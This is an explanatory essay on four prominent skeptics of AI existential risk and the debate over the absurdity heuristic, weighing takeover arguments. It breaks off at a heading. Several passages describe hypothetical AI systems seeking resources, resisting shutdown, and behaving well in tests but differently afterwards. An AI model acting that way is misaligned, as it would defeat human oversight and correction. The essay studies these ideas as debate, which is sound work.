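# Prominent skeptics who call AI existential risk implausible: Ng, Brooks, Pinker and LeCun

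## The four skeptics and the absurdity heuristic

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. Some of the researchers who build the most capable systems argue that this risk deserves serious attention now. Other well-known scientists find the idea far-fetched. The most prominent of them, Andrew Ng, Rodney Brooks, Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun, have said so publicly for about a decade.

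Ng helped start the online-course company Coursera and Google's deep-learning group, Google Brain. He calls warnings about human extinction from AI "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot maker iRobot, thinks machines with general abilities like ours are much too far off to worry about. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist known for books on language and the decline of violence, wrote in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns'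 about human extinction*).

The dispute became much louder on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that it and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) put the overnight audience at more than 100 million people. Ng, Pinker and LeCun all restated their views within a month.

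One reply to people who call a danger preposterous is that strange things happen, so sounding strange is poor evidence against it. The absurdity heuristic is the psychological tendency to dismiss claims because they sound strange. Whether it explains the four skeptics' views depends on what they are rejecting.

### The proponents' case

Proponents' accounts of the risk vary, but they share three core steps. The first is that AI may come to exceed humans in nearly all intellectual tasks, a level usually called superintelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander, a proponent, argues in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that GPT-6, one of OpenAI's language models, is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that AI will surpass humans at some point in this progression. He grants that progress will level off eventually,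 but sees no good argument that it will do so just short of human ability.

The second step is that the system's goals may differ from ours. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting a very large network until its behavior scores well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Systems with quite different goals can behave equally well in training, then behave differently in a situation that the training never covered.

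The third is that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gain resources and to resist being switched off. A machine built to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none if it is switched off. Gaining resources and staying on are called instrumental goals because they are useful for achieving other goals. The system could come into conflict with people because they control the computers and the off switch, even if it doesn't hate them.

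Even if all of this is true, extinction would also require the system to defeat people who would presumably notice at some point and fight back. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, warned that people overestimate the chance of several likely things all happening. Seven independent events that are each 90% likely all occur less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). But Yudkowsky, one of the earliest proponents of AI existential risk, thought extinction was a case where any one of several events would be enough. If a disaster can arrive by any of seven independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the chance that it arrives by at least one is 52%. The likelihood of AI takeover therefore depends a good deal on whether it requires many conditions to hold together or could happen by any of several routes, and nobody can tell which from how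 the story sounds.

### What the heuristic is and when it fails

The absurdity heuristic is the rule of thumb that the stranger a claim sounds, the less likely it is to be true. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, describes it as the mirror image of the better-known representativeness heuristic, by which people judge how likely something is from how closely it resembles the typical case. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated representativeness in a classic experiment. They described a bright, outspoken woman named Linda who had marched against nuclear power as a student, and asked 88 undergraduates to rank statements about her by probability. Of the students, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller" because the longer description looked more like Linda. But it can't be more probable, since every feminist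 bank teller is a bank teller.

The absurdity heuristic is the reverse of this. The less an event resembles what usually happens, the less probable it seems. The heuristic takes little effort and is mostly right. Nearly everything people let go of does fall, and anyone who fully considered every claim to the contrary would get nothing else done. Yudkowsky agrees, and uses the term "absurdity bias" only for three circumstances in which the heuristic gives bad results.

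One exception to the absurdity heuristic is when somebody knows the underlying law. A rising helium balloon looks absurd if all you know is that objects fall. But anyone who knows why objects fall can calculate how fast the balloon will rise, and that calculation should completely override the apparent absurdity. Yudkowsky's historical example is Lee de Forest, a radio pioneer who faced a fraud charge in 1913 for selling stock in his Radio Telephone Company. De Forest had said that the human voice would cross the Atlantic by radio before many years, and his accusers called his claims "absurd and deliberately misleading statements". Engineers at AT&T sent speech from Virginia to Paris in 1915.

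Abstract evidence can override the look of a thing even where there's no law to calculate from. Yudkowsky's example is a body of studies finding that extra spending on medicine, at the margin, does nothing for health. People who wave these away because medicine obviously cures are letting a surface rule beat the data. (They might also have better reasons for doubt, and Yudkowsky is careful to say that not every failure to accept evidence is this one.)

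The remaining circumstance, and the most important for forecasts, is when the surface of things changes so much over the period in question that resemblance to the present is no guide at all. Yudkowsky thinks this is true of the future over spans of fifty years or so. He does not conclude that anything can happen. He says that none of the twentieth-century events that would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth broke the law of conservation of energy, known since 1850. A commenter replied that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists rescued the law by counting mass as energy. So even the deep rules change somewhat, though far less than the surface ones.

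No law lets us calculate whether a superintelligence would take over, so the balloon example helps neither side of the debate over AI risk. The three-step case for the risk is abstract information, but it is an argument rather than a measurement, and a skeptic may reasonably find it weak. The proponents' best argument is that the surface is unstable. In 2007 Yudkowsky listed "machines thinking" among events that strike people as absurd, along with eggs unscrambling themselves and the dead coming back to life. In October 2026 Alexander mentioned in passing that an OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

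### Is it worse than guessing?

Yudkowsky also makes the bolder claim that over the last few centuries the heuristic has "done worse than maximum entropy", which means spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. If he is right, then on yes-or-no questions, giving every strange prediction a 50% chance would have been more accurate than dismissing it as absurd.

Several readers objected in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. One pointed out that things that sounded absurd a hundred years ago and then happened are a highly selected sample. A fair count has to include every strange prediction people made in 1900, and most of those are forgotten because nothing came of them. Another quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at some geniuses, but "they also laughed at Bozo the Clown."

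One can work out how much this objection matters. The logarithmic score of a forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and everything else is negative, with very heavy losses for having been nearly certain and wrong. Suppose that 10% of absurd-sounding claims come true. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% then averages 0.1 × ln 0.01 + 0.9 × ln 0.99, or about −0.47. The same sum for other forecasts gives this:

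| Probability given to each claim | Score if it comes true | Score if it doesn't | Average if 10% come true | Does worse than saying 50% once this share comes true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | – |
| 10% | −2.30 | −0.11 | −0.33 | about 27% |
| 1% | −4.61 | −0.01 | −0.47 | about 15% |
| One in ten million | −16.12 | almost 0 | −1.61 | about 4% |

When the true probability is 10%, saying 10% scores best, but someone who laughs and says 1% still comfortably beats someone who shrugs and says 50%. One commenter defended Yudkowsky with nearly this example, observing that each miss lowers the scoffer's score by a factor of ten, which far outweighs the small gains on the nine hits. That is correct if the scoffer is compared with someone who says 10%, but it is wrong for Yudkowsky's comparison, which was with someone who says 50%.

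Someone who gives every absurd-sounding claim a 1% chance would do worse than maximum entropy, which gives each claim 50%, only if more than about 15% of the claims came true. Yudkowsky offers no count, and 15% looks high for all the odd things that people have predicted. His argument still holds if calling an outcome absurd means giving it a probability of zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and so one surprise is enough. Few people mean quite that, but some come close. In 2023 Ng put the odds of AI causing human extinction at roughly one in ten million over a century. Somebody who gave that number to every strange claim would do worse than maximum entropy once about 4% of them came true.

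People who use such extreme odds tend to use them badly. Yudkowsky's 2006 draft describes a 1977 experiment in which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and what odds they would give that they were right. Answers given at 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time. Answers given at a million to one or more were right 90% of the time, which averages −1.38 at best on the logarithmic score, twice the loss from saying 50% every time. The experiment suggests that people often say "a million to one" to express strong feeling, but it doesn't show how often strange predictions come true, because each question had two plausible answers.

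The arithmetic can't settle which class of claims AI risk belongs to, and the estimate depends almost entirely on that choice. The risk that proponents describe fits two classes. One is prophecies of the end of the world, none of which has come true, though that record is weaker evidence than it seems because nobody would be around to count one that had. The other is predictions that a machine would someday do what only people could do, and the share of those that came true is surely well above 15%.

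### Who has made the charge, and against whom

It is hard to find anyone accusing a named person of relying on the absurdity heuristic. Yudkowsky writes in his post that people respond "That's absurd!" more violently to projections of future technology than to other odd claims, but he names no critic of AI risk. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Alexander lists AI risk among the things he believes that many people have found self-evidently absurd, without saying which people. The campaign group PauseAI uses a related idea, normalcy bias, to explain why most people dismiss the danger when they first hear about it. A search found no explicit use of the term "absurdity heuristic" against Pinker or LeCun.

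For Ng and Brooks, the best guide is Luke Muehlhauser's index, *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (2015). Muehlhauser had until that year run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to Yudkowsky's own organization, so he almost certainly knew the term "absurdity heuristic". He tagged each reply with the issues in dispute, but absurdity is not among the tags for the four skeptics or anyone else on the list. He tagged his own replies to Ng and LeCun "timelines" and "malevolence confusion". Rob Bensinger's reply to Brooks has both of those tags and "narrow AI", while Olle Häggström's reply to Pinker has only "malevolence confusion". "Timelines" covers disputes over how soon any of this could happen. "Malevolence confusion" is the mistaken belief that proponents fear machines turning evil, when their argument about instrumental goals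 doesn't require ill will.

A few words of tagging are weak evidence of what the replies contain, but they show that a well-informed proponent thought the skeptics had got the argument wrong, rather than refused to listen to it. *Munk AI debate*, an essay a proponent wrote after LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had argued against the risk on stage, similarly looks for the beliefs underlying their view and considers how one might change their minds. Alexander did complain in September 2026 that Pinker had been "calling us paranoid and preposterous", but he then answered Pinker's arguments in order. Pinker resumed the exchange in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

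So the charge is mostly a general one, about how people at large react. It could still be true of the four.

### Telling a sound use from a bad one

Alexander was defending himself in his Neom essay. He had made fun of Neom, a Saudi project that included a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. His main argument was that this was absurd, and a reader asked whether he was showing the same bias he warned others about.

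His reply is that every argument dismisses something as absurd at some point. Suppose he had calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget. He would be assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check that against their past projects, but then he'd be assuming that they have no secret construction technology. Each check would rest on another assumption, and eventually he would have to stop and say "come on". He thinks a writer should stop at the first level where the people on the other side agree. Nobody was defending Neom to him, so he could stop at once. He objects to writers who claim to settle a question with people on both sides and then fall back on ridicule. As a young man he read a book of bad studies claiming to prove extrasensory perception and went looking for rebuttals. He found only people laughing at the book, which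 didn't help him even though they were right.

By this standard, calling AI risk "preposterous" is not an adequate argument in 2026, whatever it was worth in 2015. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's account and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He may be badly mistaken, but there are plainly people on both sides of the question.

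Alexander offers what he calls parts of a mediocre answer for someone thinking alone. He suggests making predictions and keeping score. If things given a 1% chance happen a third of the time, the person is stopping their consideration of claims too early. He also suggests looking again when someone trusted asks, occasionally checking something one is sure of, and asking why a claim came to one's attention at all. A random number is not worth considering, but if a government spends $500 billion on a building, one has to explain the spending before dismissing the building. Alexander explains it by a megalomaniac king and frightened advisers.

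The skeptics offer explanations of why people warn about AI, but their explanations differ. Ng says that the industry stokes fear to win publicity and shape regulation. LeCun told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", and blames paranoia among believers in effective altruism, a philosophical movement very concerned with AI. Alexander distrusts this way of arguing, even when he uses it himself, because explaining why people believe something doesn't show that they are wrong. Telling a skeptic that he has fallen for the absurdity heuristic doesn't show that he is wrong either. Yudkowsky warned in 2006 that knowing about biases does harm when people look for them only in their opponents.

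In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) sorts the arguments into layers: the objections that occur to everyone at first, the standard answers to those, and the answers to the answers. He admits that until recently his own objections belonged to the first layer. Digital Trends' *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown* reports that LeCun, some years ago, called the threat "preposterously ridiculous" and immediately added that the fear of a takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines". Calling the threat ridiculous gives no reason to dismiss it, but the remark about human nature does, and people who take the risk seriously have to answer it. That reason would count just as much if AI takeover sounded as ordinary as a bank failure. Each of the four skeptics should be judged on the argument that remains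 once the strangeness of the idea is set aside.

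## Arguments that the danger is too remote: Ng and Brooks

Ng and Brooks both build AI for a living, and neither thinks machines as capable as people are impossible. Their main objection is that worrying about such machines now wastes effort because they are so far off.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng first made his best-known remark to explain what he chose to work on. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he doesn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Centuries from now, pollution might be killing people who have settled Mars, and someone might ask how he could not care. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now."

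Ng claimed that the danger is perhaps hundreds of years away, that nobody can usefully work on it yet, and that it distracts from a nearer problem, the loss of jobs to software. He was very unsure of the date, saying that some AI might turn evil in hundreds of years or in thousands and adding "I don't know". He thought human-level AI needed new ideas because English-to-Chinese translation programs had by then processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

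Ng left most of this out when he repeated the line. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes him telling a conference that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." In *Andrew Ng Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, an answer first posted on Quora, he added "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" and complained that policymakers were misallocating resources "to address a phantom". He used the comparison again at Stanford's business school, where he said that hype about evil AI was whitewashing the more serious issue of job displacement (Lynch, 2017).

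In 2015 Ng explained why he worked on something other than AI risk. The shortened version of his explanation made the worry sound silly and left out his "I don't know." Higginbotham reports that Ng didn't object to other people setting up committees to study the problem, but didn't want to sit on one himself.

Readers of the forum LessWrong disagreed about the remark almost at once. In the thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), one commenter defended Ng, saying he had claimed only that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. The commenter thought this was accurate even for someone who had looked into it. The person who started the thread replied that Ng was suggesting AI risk was ridiculous by comparing it to something that would be absurd to work on.

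Ng's comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars contains an argument that doesn't depend on how strange it sounds. He could have made the same argument by saying that he doesn't design flood defenses for towns that nobody has founded, and nobody would have laughed. But much of the comparison's popularity probably comes from its strangeness.

### Replies to the Mars comparison

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answers Ng in his book *Human Compatible*, from which he adapted *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He argues that when to start worrying depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. Russell also thinks Ng picked the wrong comparison, because nobody is trying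 to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending heavily on more capable AI. He suggests comparing AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

This answers "it is far away" well, but it is a weaker answer to "I don't know how to work on it". Astronomers know what an asteroid is and can calculate its path. In 2015 nobody knew what a human-level AI would look like, and Ng could fairly ask what a safety researcher was supposed to study. Rob Bensinger gives a better reply in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He points out that cryptographers had made progress on codes meant to withstand quantum computers well before anyone had a quantum computer that could break the old ones. He adds that learning general AI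 is 200 years away would be little comfort if safe general AI were 250 years away.

In 2015, Ng said he saw no path for software "to turn evil" and went on to talk about sentience. Muehlhauser labeled his reply to Ng "malevolence confusion", and the label fits Ng's wording, because a machine can pursue instrumental goals without being evil or sentient.

The complaint that worrying about extinction wastes attention needed for unemployment is different, because it assumes that the risk of extinction is negligible and so can't help show that it is. If the risk isn't negligible, people may have to think about both problems.

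### One chance in ten million

Ng gave a much fuller account on 6 December 2023, in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). He proposed listing the steps that a catastrophe would require, estimating the probability of each and multiplying. For an AI takeover that kills everyone within a century, his steps were:

- A leading AI system goes rogue and, on purpose or by accident, adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 0.1%.
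- The other leading systems fail to notice it and stop it: less than 1%.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill every human, perhaps through nuclear weapons: less than 1%.

Multiplying 0.001 by 0.01 and 0.01 gives one in ten million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and said it rested on "debatable assumptions", among them that the dangerous system would be one of the best in the world. He still concluded that the risk was "vanishingly small".

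This is a real argument that doesn't rely on the idea sounding odd. It also avoids the confusion about malevolence, since Ng's example is an AI that is asked to cut carbon emissions and decides to do so by removing the people. But his first step considers only how likely a system is to pick a goal that involves wiping out humanity, while proponents' argument about instrumental goals applies to almost any goal. Ng's 0.1% may be right for the scenario he considers, but it isn't an estimate of the broader risk that concerns proponents.

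The other two figures are doubtful for a different reason. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Companies train their systems in similar ways, so whatever made one system go wrong might well have affected its rivals, and rivals with the same fault would be less likely to stop it. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, but if the chance that the rivals fail to stop it is 30% rather than 1%, and the chance that the rogue system then finds the means is 10%, the result is about one in 33,000, even with Ng's 0.1% unchanged.

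Anyone making an estimate this small also has to allow for the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Suppose someone is 90% sure that Ng's figure is right, and thinks the risk over the century is 1% if it isn't. Their overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about one in a thousand. This is ten thousand times Ng's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that he is wrong. Ng could correctly reply that one can inflate any wild claim this way, including his own example that radio waves from Earth might lead aliens to find us and wipe us out, which he says he can't disprove. The calculation matters only if there is some reason to give the alternative a 10% chance, and proponents offer the argument about instrumental goals as that reason.

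Ng told the senators that most arguments for extinction boil down to "it could happen", which he thinks leaves very little to answer. To explain why people believe these arguments, he quoted Kahneman on how images of tsunamis lead people to overestimate the chance of one. He suggested that people, including some AI scientists, similarly overestimate the chance of an AI catastrophe because it is vivid. Proponents make the opposite charge against skeptics, that they rely on the absurdity heuristic and underrate the danger because it is unfamiliar. Both effects are real, but neither helps much in estimating the probability.

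### What Ng kept from 2015

By 2023 Ng had effectively given up the claim that nobody can usefully work on the problem. He asked Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop realistic risk scenarios and estimate the odds of each. He also no longer relied on "hundreds of years", since his estimate covers one century and allows for "a future AI".

Ng kept arguing that talk of extinction is a distraction, but his concern about what it distracts from changed. In 2023 he feared it would divert politicians from AI products that are already risky and put students off the field. In September 2026 he called the warnings science fiction and wanted engineering risks to come first. Constantin notes that a single paragraph of the European Union's AI Act names both the risks Ng wants prioritized and the loss of control he dismisses, so a legislature can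 evidently attend to both at once.

Ng's most consistently repeated premise is that he can't see how the danger would arise. He saw no "realistic path" in 2015 and no "plausible path" in 2023. By 2023 he had talked to many of the leading people who worry about extinction, so he can't fairly be accused of refusing to listen. But an expert's failure to see a path is only moderate evidence that there isn't one, especially when other experts think they see one.

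He has made broader claims about motives over time while saying less about timing. In 2023 he said that large companies hype fear to win rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, that nonprofits invent dangers to raise money, and that individuals earn speaking fees. He granted that some people spreading the fears were sincere. In 2026 he accused the whole industry and said it was repeating what it had done earlier in the boom. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, had examined the resignation posts that followed Coxon's and attributed them to imitation rather than coordination.

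Motives matter to someone relying on experts' judgment, because a warning is weaker evidence when the person giving it profits from it, but they don't affect the danger itself. The same caution would apply to Ng, since he runs an investment firm, AI Fund, which stands to gain if the public is relaxed about AI.

### Brooks on malevolent machines

Three months before Ng's interview, Brooks argued in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), republished by Robohub, that everyone should relax because malevolent AI was not coming in the next few hundred years. Machine learning could tell whether a picture showed a cat but had no grasp of what a cat is. The Roomba, his old company's vacuum cleaner, could find its way around furniture and circle a dirty patch until it was clean, but didn't know that people existed. To succeed, a malevolent machine would need intentions, a deep understanding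 of humans, and hands or tools good enough to outmaneuver them. Brooks thought each of these was much harder than getting an airplane to land on a branch like a bird, which no one managed until airplanes had existed for over a century.

Brooks then cited a study of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, in which experts had done no better than anyone else. "No one knows, they just guess," he concluded, and repeated his advice to relax. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, called this a curious step, since if nobody knows, human-level AI could come soon or late, and nobody should be very confident either way.

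Bensinger makes Sotala's point with an example from aviation. Someone in 1850 who knew about all the failed flying machines could reasonably have doubted that one would work within 60 years, but not have been confident that it would take centuries. He admits that we might instead be in the position of someone in 1750. Brooks could have answered that his career spent learning how hard robotics is was better evidence than past forecasts. That experience is a fair reason to expect a long wait, but it doesn't justify being sure of one.

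Bensinger also objects to Brooks's claim that a dangerous AI would have to be malevolent. He quotes Russell's explanation of how a system could do great harm without malice. A machine optimizing something that depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values, because its objective doesn't constrain them. For example, a delivery system designed only to minimize delivery time would have vans drive as fast as they can, endangering pedestrians without intending to hurt them. Bensinger's reply shows that malevolence isn't necessary, but it doesn't remove Brooks's other requirement, since a machine would still have to understand people fairly well to outwit them.

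### The seven errors

Brooks wrote a longer essay on the subject in September 2017, *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*. He divides predictions into four kinds: that people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that act in the world much as living beings do; that AI will improve itself without limit in a "singularity"; that very capable machines will have values that don't match ours; and that machines will hate us and destroy us. He lists seven mistakes and identifies which kinds of prediction each distorts.

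| Error | What people get wrong, according to Brooks | Predictions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Over- and underestimating | They expect too much of a technology soon and too little later | All four |
| Imagining magic | They give future technology no limits | Singularity, mismatched values, hatred |
| Performance versus competence | They see a machine do one task and assume the abilities of a person who could do it | AGI, singularity, mismatched values |
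| Suitcase words | They take words like "learn" to mean for machines what they mean for people | AGI, singularity |
| Exponentials | They assume that rapid growth will go on | AGI and, above all, singularity |
| Hollywood scenarios | They change one thing and leave the rest of the world as it is | Mismatched values, hatred |
| Speed of deployment | They forget how slowly factories and equipment change | Singularity, mismatched values, hatred |

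Brooks uses plenty of ridicule in the essay. He calls belief in the singularity "techno religion" and says that imagining hateful machines must make people "feel tingly". But he also says that AGI is of course possible in principle, and that he would never have gone into the field otherwise. He thinks it is much further away than most pundits do, and that people may not be clever enough to build it.

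On mismatched values, Brooks criticizes a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paper clips turns everything in reach into them. He says no such program could exist, because one smart enough to subvert human society would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell replies that the machine might understand this and carry on anyway if its goal doesn't include avoiding those problems. Russell's logic is right, because a machine can know what people want without having that as its goal. But he goes too far in calling the behavior "inevitable". It follows if a machine single-mindedly pursues a fixed goal that leaves out something important, and whether training produces such machines is a separate question.

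Brooks argues that people who worry about AGI treat it like magic. He compares them to Isaac Newton being handed an iPhone. Newton couldn't explain it, so he couldn't guess its limits, and he might expect it to run forever or turn lead into gold. People who worry about AGI tell Brooks that he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, which he says "is not an argument". Nobody can refute their claims, he says, because nobody knows the limits of a technology that hasn't been built.

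The complaint would also apply to an ordinary claim. If a salesman said that a new battery could meet any demand a city might place on it, an engineer would want to see a number. Some proponents' arguments are open to the same complaint. When people say that we could just switch a dangerous machine off, Russell answers that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. He compares this to trying to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by just putting stones on the right squares. But anyone could check AlphaGo's record of games, while Russell assumes that his machine has whatever ability his answer requires.

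However, not knowing the limits of something doesn't show that it is safe. Brooks's own story also suggests that people can underestimate a technology they don't understand. In the blog version, he wonders whether Newton would guess that the phone could be used to talk to people anywhere in the world. It can, and Newton might easily have missed it. (In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, the edited version for MIT Technology Review, somebody demonstrates a phone call to Newton, so he doesn't have to guess.) Brooks's objection refutes anyone who claims unlimited power for AI, but the argument for existential risk doesn't depend on that claim. A machine would only have to be sufficiently better than people at the things that determine who is in control. Russell points out that many other species survive only because humans allow it, and human intelligence is limited.

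**Performance and competence.** If a stranger tells you that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee, you assume she knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether you can eat one. In 2017 a program could label the photograph without being able to answer either question. Brooks had made the same argument in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), using a picture of a baby with a stuffed toy. The argument doesn't depend on strangeness, because it applies to buying any software that did well in a demonstration. A current chatbot can answer the Frisbee questions easily, but the distinction between performance and competence still holds. It gives a reason to distrust anyone who infers from a few impressive results that AI can already do everything a person can, but no reason to think that machines will never have the broader competence, and Brooks doesn't say that it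 does.

Brooks argues that exponential growth can stop, and his best example is the iPod. From 2003 to 2007 the memory of a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes to 160. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The top iPhone that year had 256, because once a device could hold everybody's music, customers stopped paying for more. Growth can also run into a physical limit, or may never have been exponential, as Brooks thinks is the case with AI. He considered the success of deep learning an isolated event, thirty years in the making, with no law for predicting when the next one would come.

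This is a sound objection to predicting a date by extending a curve. It bears less on whether the danger is real, and Brooks labels the mistake as one that distorts forecasts of AGI and the singularity rather than claims about mismatched values. Alexander argues that a curve that flattens may do so above human ability. The iPod is also a doubtful guide to demand, because a person has only so much music to store, while it is hard to see when companies would decide they had enough cheap expert labor.

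**Hollywood scenarios.** Brooks thinks that people who fear superintelligence mistakenly imagine one astonishing machine in a world otherwise like today's. *Blade Runner* makes the same mistake when a detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call a robot who is almost indistinguishable from a woman. Brooks expects less capable machines to come first. Some would be grumpy or annoying, and later ones would be belligerent, before any were murderous. People would adjust both the machines and the world along the way. Forecasters of any new product can make this error, so his objection doesn't depend on superintelligence seeming strange.

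This argument is probably the strongest of the four against a sudden takeover. It also supports Ng's second step, since in a world full of other AI systems, some might raise the alarm. It assumes, though, that the early machines will show their faults. People could easily spot a grumpy machine, but they would get no such warning from one that behaves well in every test and differently in a situation the tests never covered. People used to a long run of helpful machines may also be less careful with the next one. Even when the warnings are clear, somebody has to study them and work out what to change, and in 2014 Brooks called worrying about intentionally evil AI "an immense waste of time".

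## Arguments that the danger misunderstands intelligence: Pinker and LeCun

Much of what Ng and Brooks say loses force as AI improves, but Pinker and LeCun's objection could still hold if machines became superhuman. They think people who warn of existential risk misunderstand intelligence, and that even a very intelligent machine would have no reason to take over unless somebody gave it one.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

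Pinker made his case in "Existential Threats", a chapter of his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and in "Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas", an essay in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. In the essay, he defines intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal" and argues that the goal comes from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, which is competitive, so our reasoning comes with a desire to beat rivals and accumulate resources. A machine that engineers design needn't have that desire, however intelligent it is.

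Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't determine goals, and most people who worry about AI risk would agree. Their worry starts there, because it means a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. Pinker's argument omits instrumental goals, which could lead a machine to seek power without any inborn desire for it.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, explained this to Pinker in person. In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, Häggström (2019) recalls describing the difference between final and instrumental goals at a panel in Brussels in October 2017. Minutes later, he writes, Pinker made a claim that the explanation was meant to prevent. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, made the same point more bluntly in September 2026. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that AI "may derive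 subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even with no bad actor involved.

The reply shows that a machine without our evolutionary history could still want power. It doesn't show how strongly any real system would want power, or that the system would get it. Pinker argues separately that a rogue machine would need faster processors, electricity and robots, and that without human cooperation it would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". This argument was stronger when AI systems mostly labeled photographs in laboratories than it is now that companies give them work to do.

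### Clever enough to take over, too foolish to understand

Pinker also considers machines that do harm without wanting to dominate anyone. His examples are an AI that floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam, and one that covers the galaxy with tiny smiley faces because its makers trained it on pictures of smiling people. He calls such stories "self-refuting" because they assume that people could be gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine, yet idiotic enough to give it control of the universe "without testing how it works". They also assume that the machine could be brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet misunderstand what its makers meant. Pinker thinks that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends are part of intelligence itself, so engineers couldn't build a superintelligence and forget to include them.

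This argument has held up in one respect. The literal-minded genie was a poor guide to how language models handle requests. A current chatbot asked how to get more paper clips will suggest office suppliers, without having to be told to avoid destructive methods.

But the argument fits badly with Pinker's account of intelligence. If goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", then intelligence can't guarantee that a machine wants what we want. The machine could understand that people object and still have no reason to stop, which was Russell's answer to Brooks. Pinker has to assume that intelligence comes with no goals when he dismisses the fear of domination, but that it comes with sensible ones when he dismisses the paper clip scenario. He could repair this by saying that engineers will give the machine the goal of doing what people mean, in which case more intelligence would help. His argument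 would then depend on whether training reliably produces that goal and whether anyone could tell if it hadn't.

### Testing and the culture of safety

Pinker argues that testing exists to prevent such dangers. He points out that deaths from accidents at work, at home and on the road have fallen by more than 95%, and often 99%, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers achieved this by studying accident statistics and changing rules and designs. He says people who predict an AI disaster write as if none of this had happened and engineers will suddenly give untested machines control of the world.

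This argument reflects Pinker's more general view that norms and institutions determine what a technology does to a society. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told Pinker's class of graduate students not to work on speech recognition because he could imagine no use for it except government surveillance, but people now use it for tasks such as dictating shopping lists.

The safety record is good evidence about most technologies, and probably about most of the harm AI will do. However, much of the improvement in safety came from fixing designs after people died, and nobody can do that after an accident that kills everyone. Engineers would have to learn from smaller failures, which works if those failures resemble the large one and if a system that passes its tests will also behave well afterwards.

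Pinker admits that one can always imagine a doomsday computer that is malevolent, all-powerful and impossible to switch off. His advice is "Don't build one." Many people who consider AI an existential risk would welcome this as government policy.

### Fatalism and the 2013 survey

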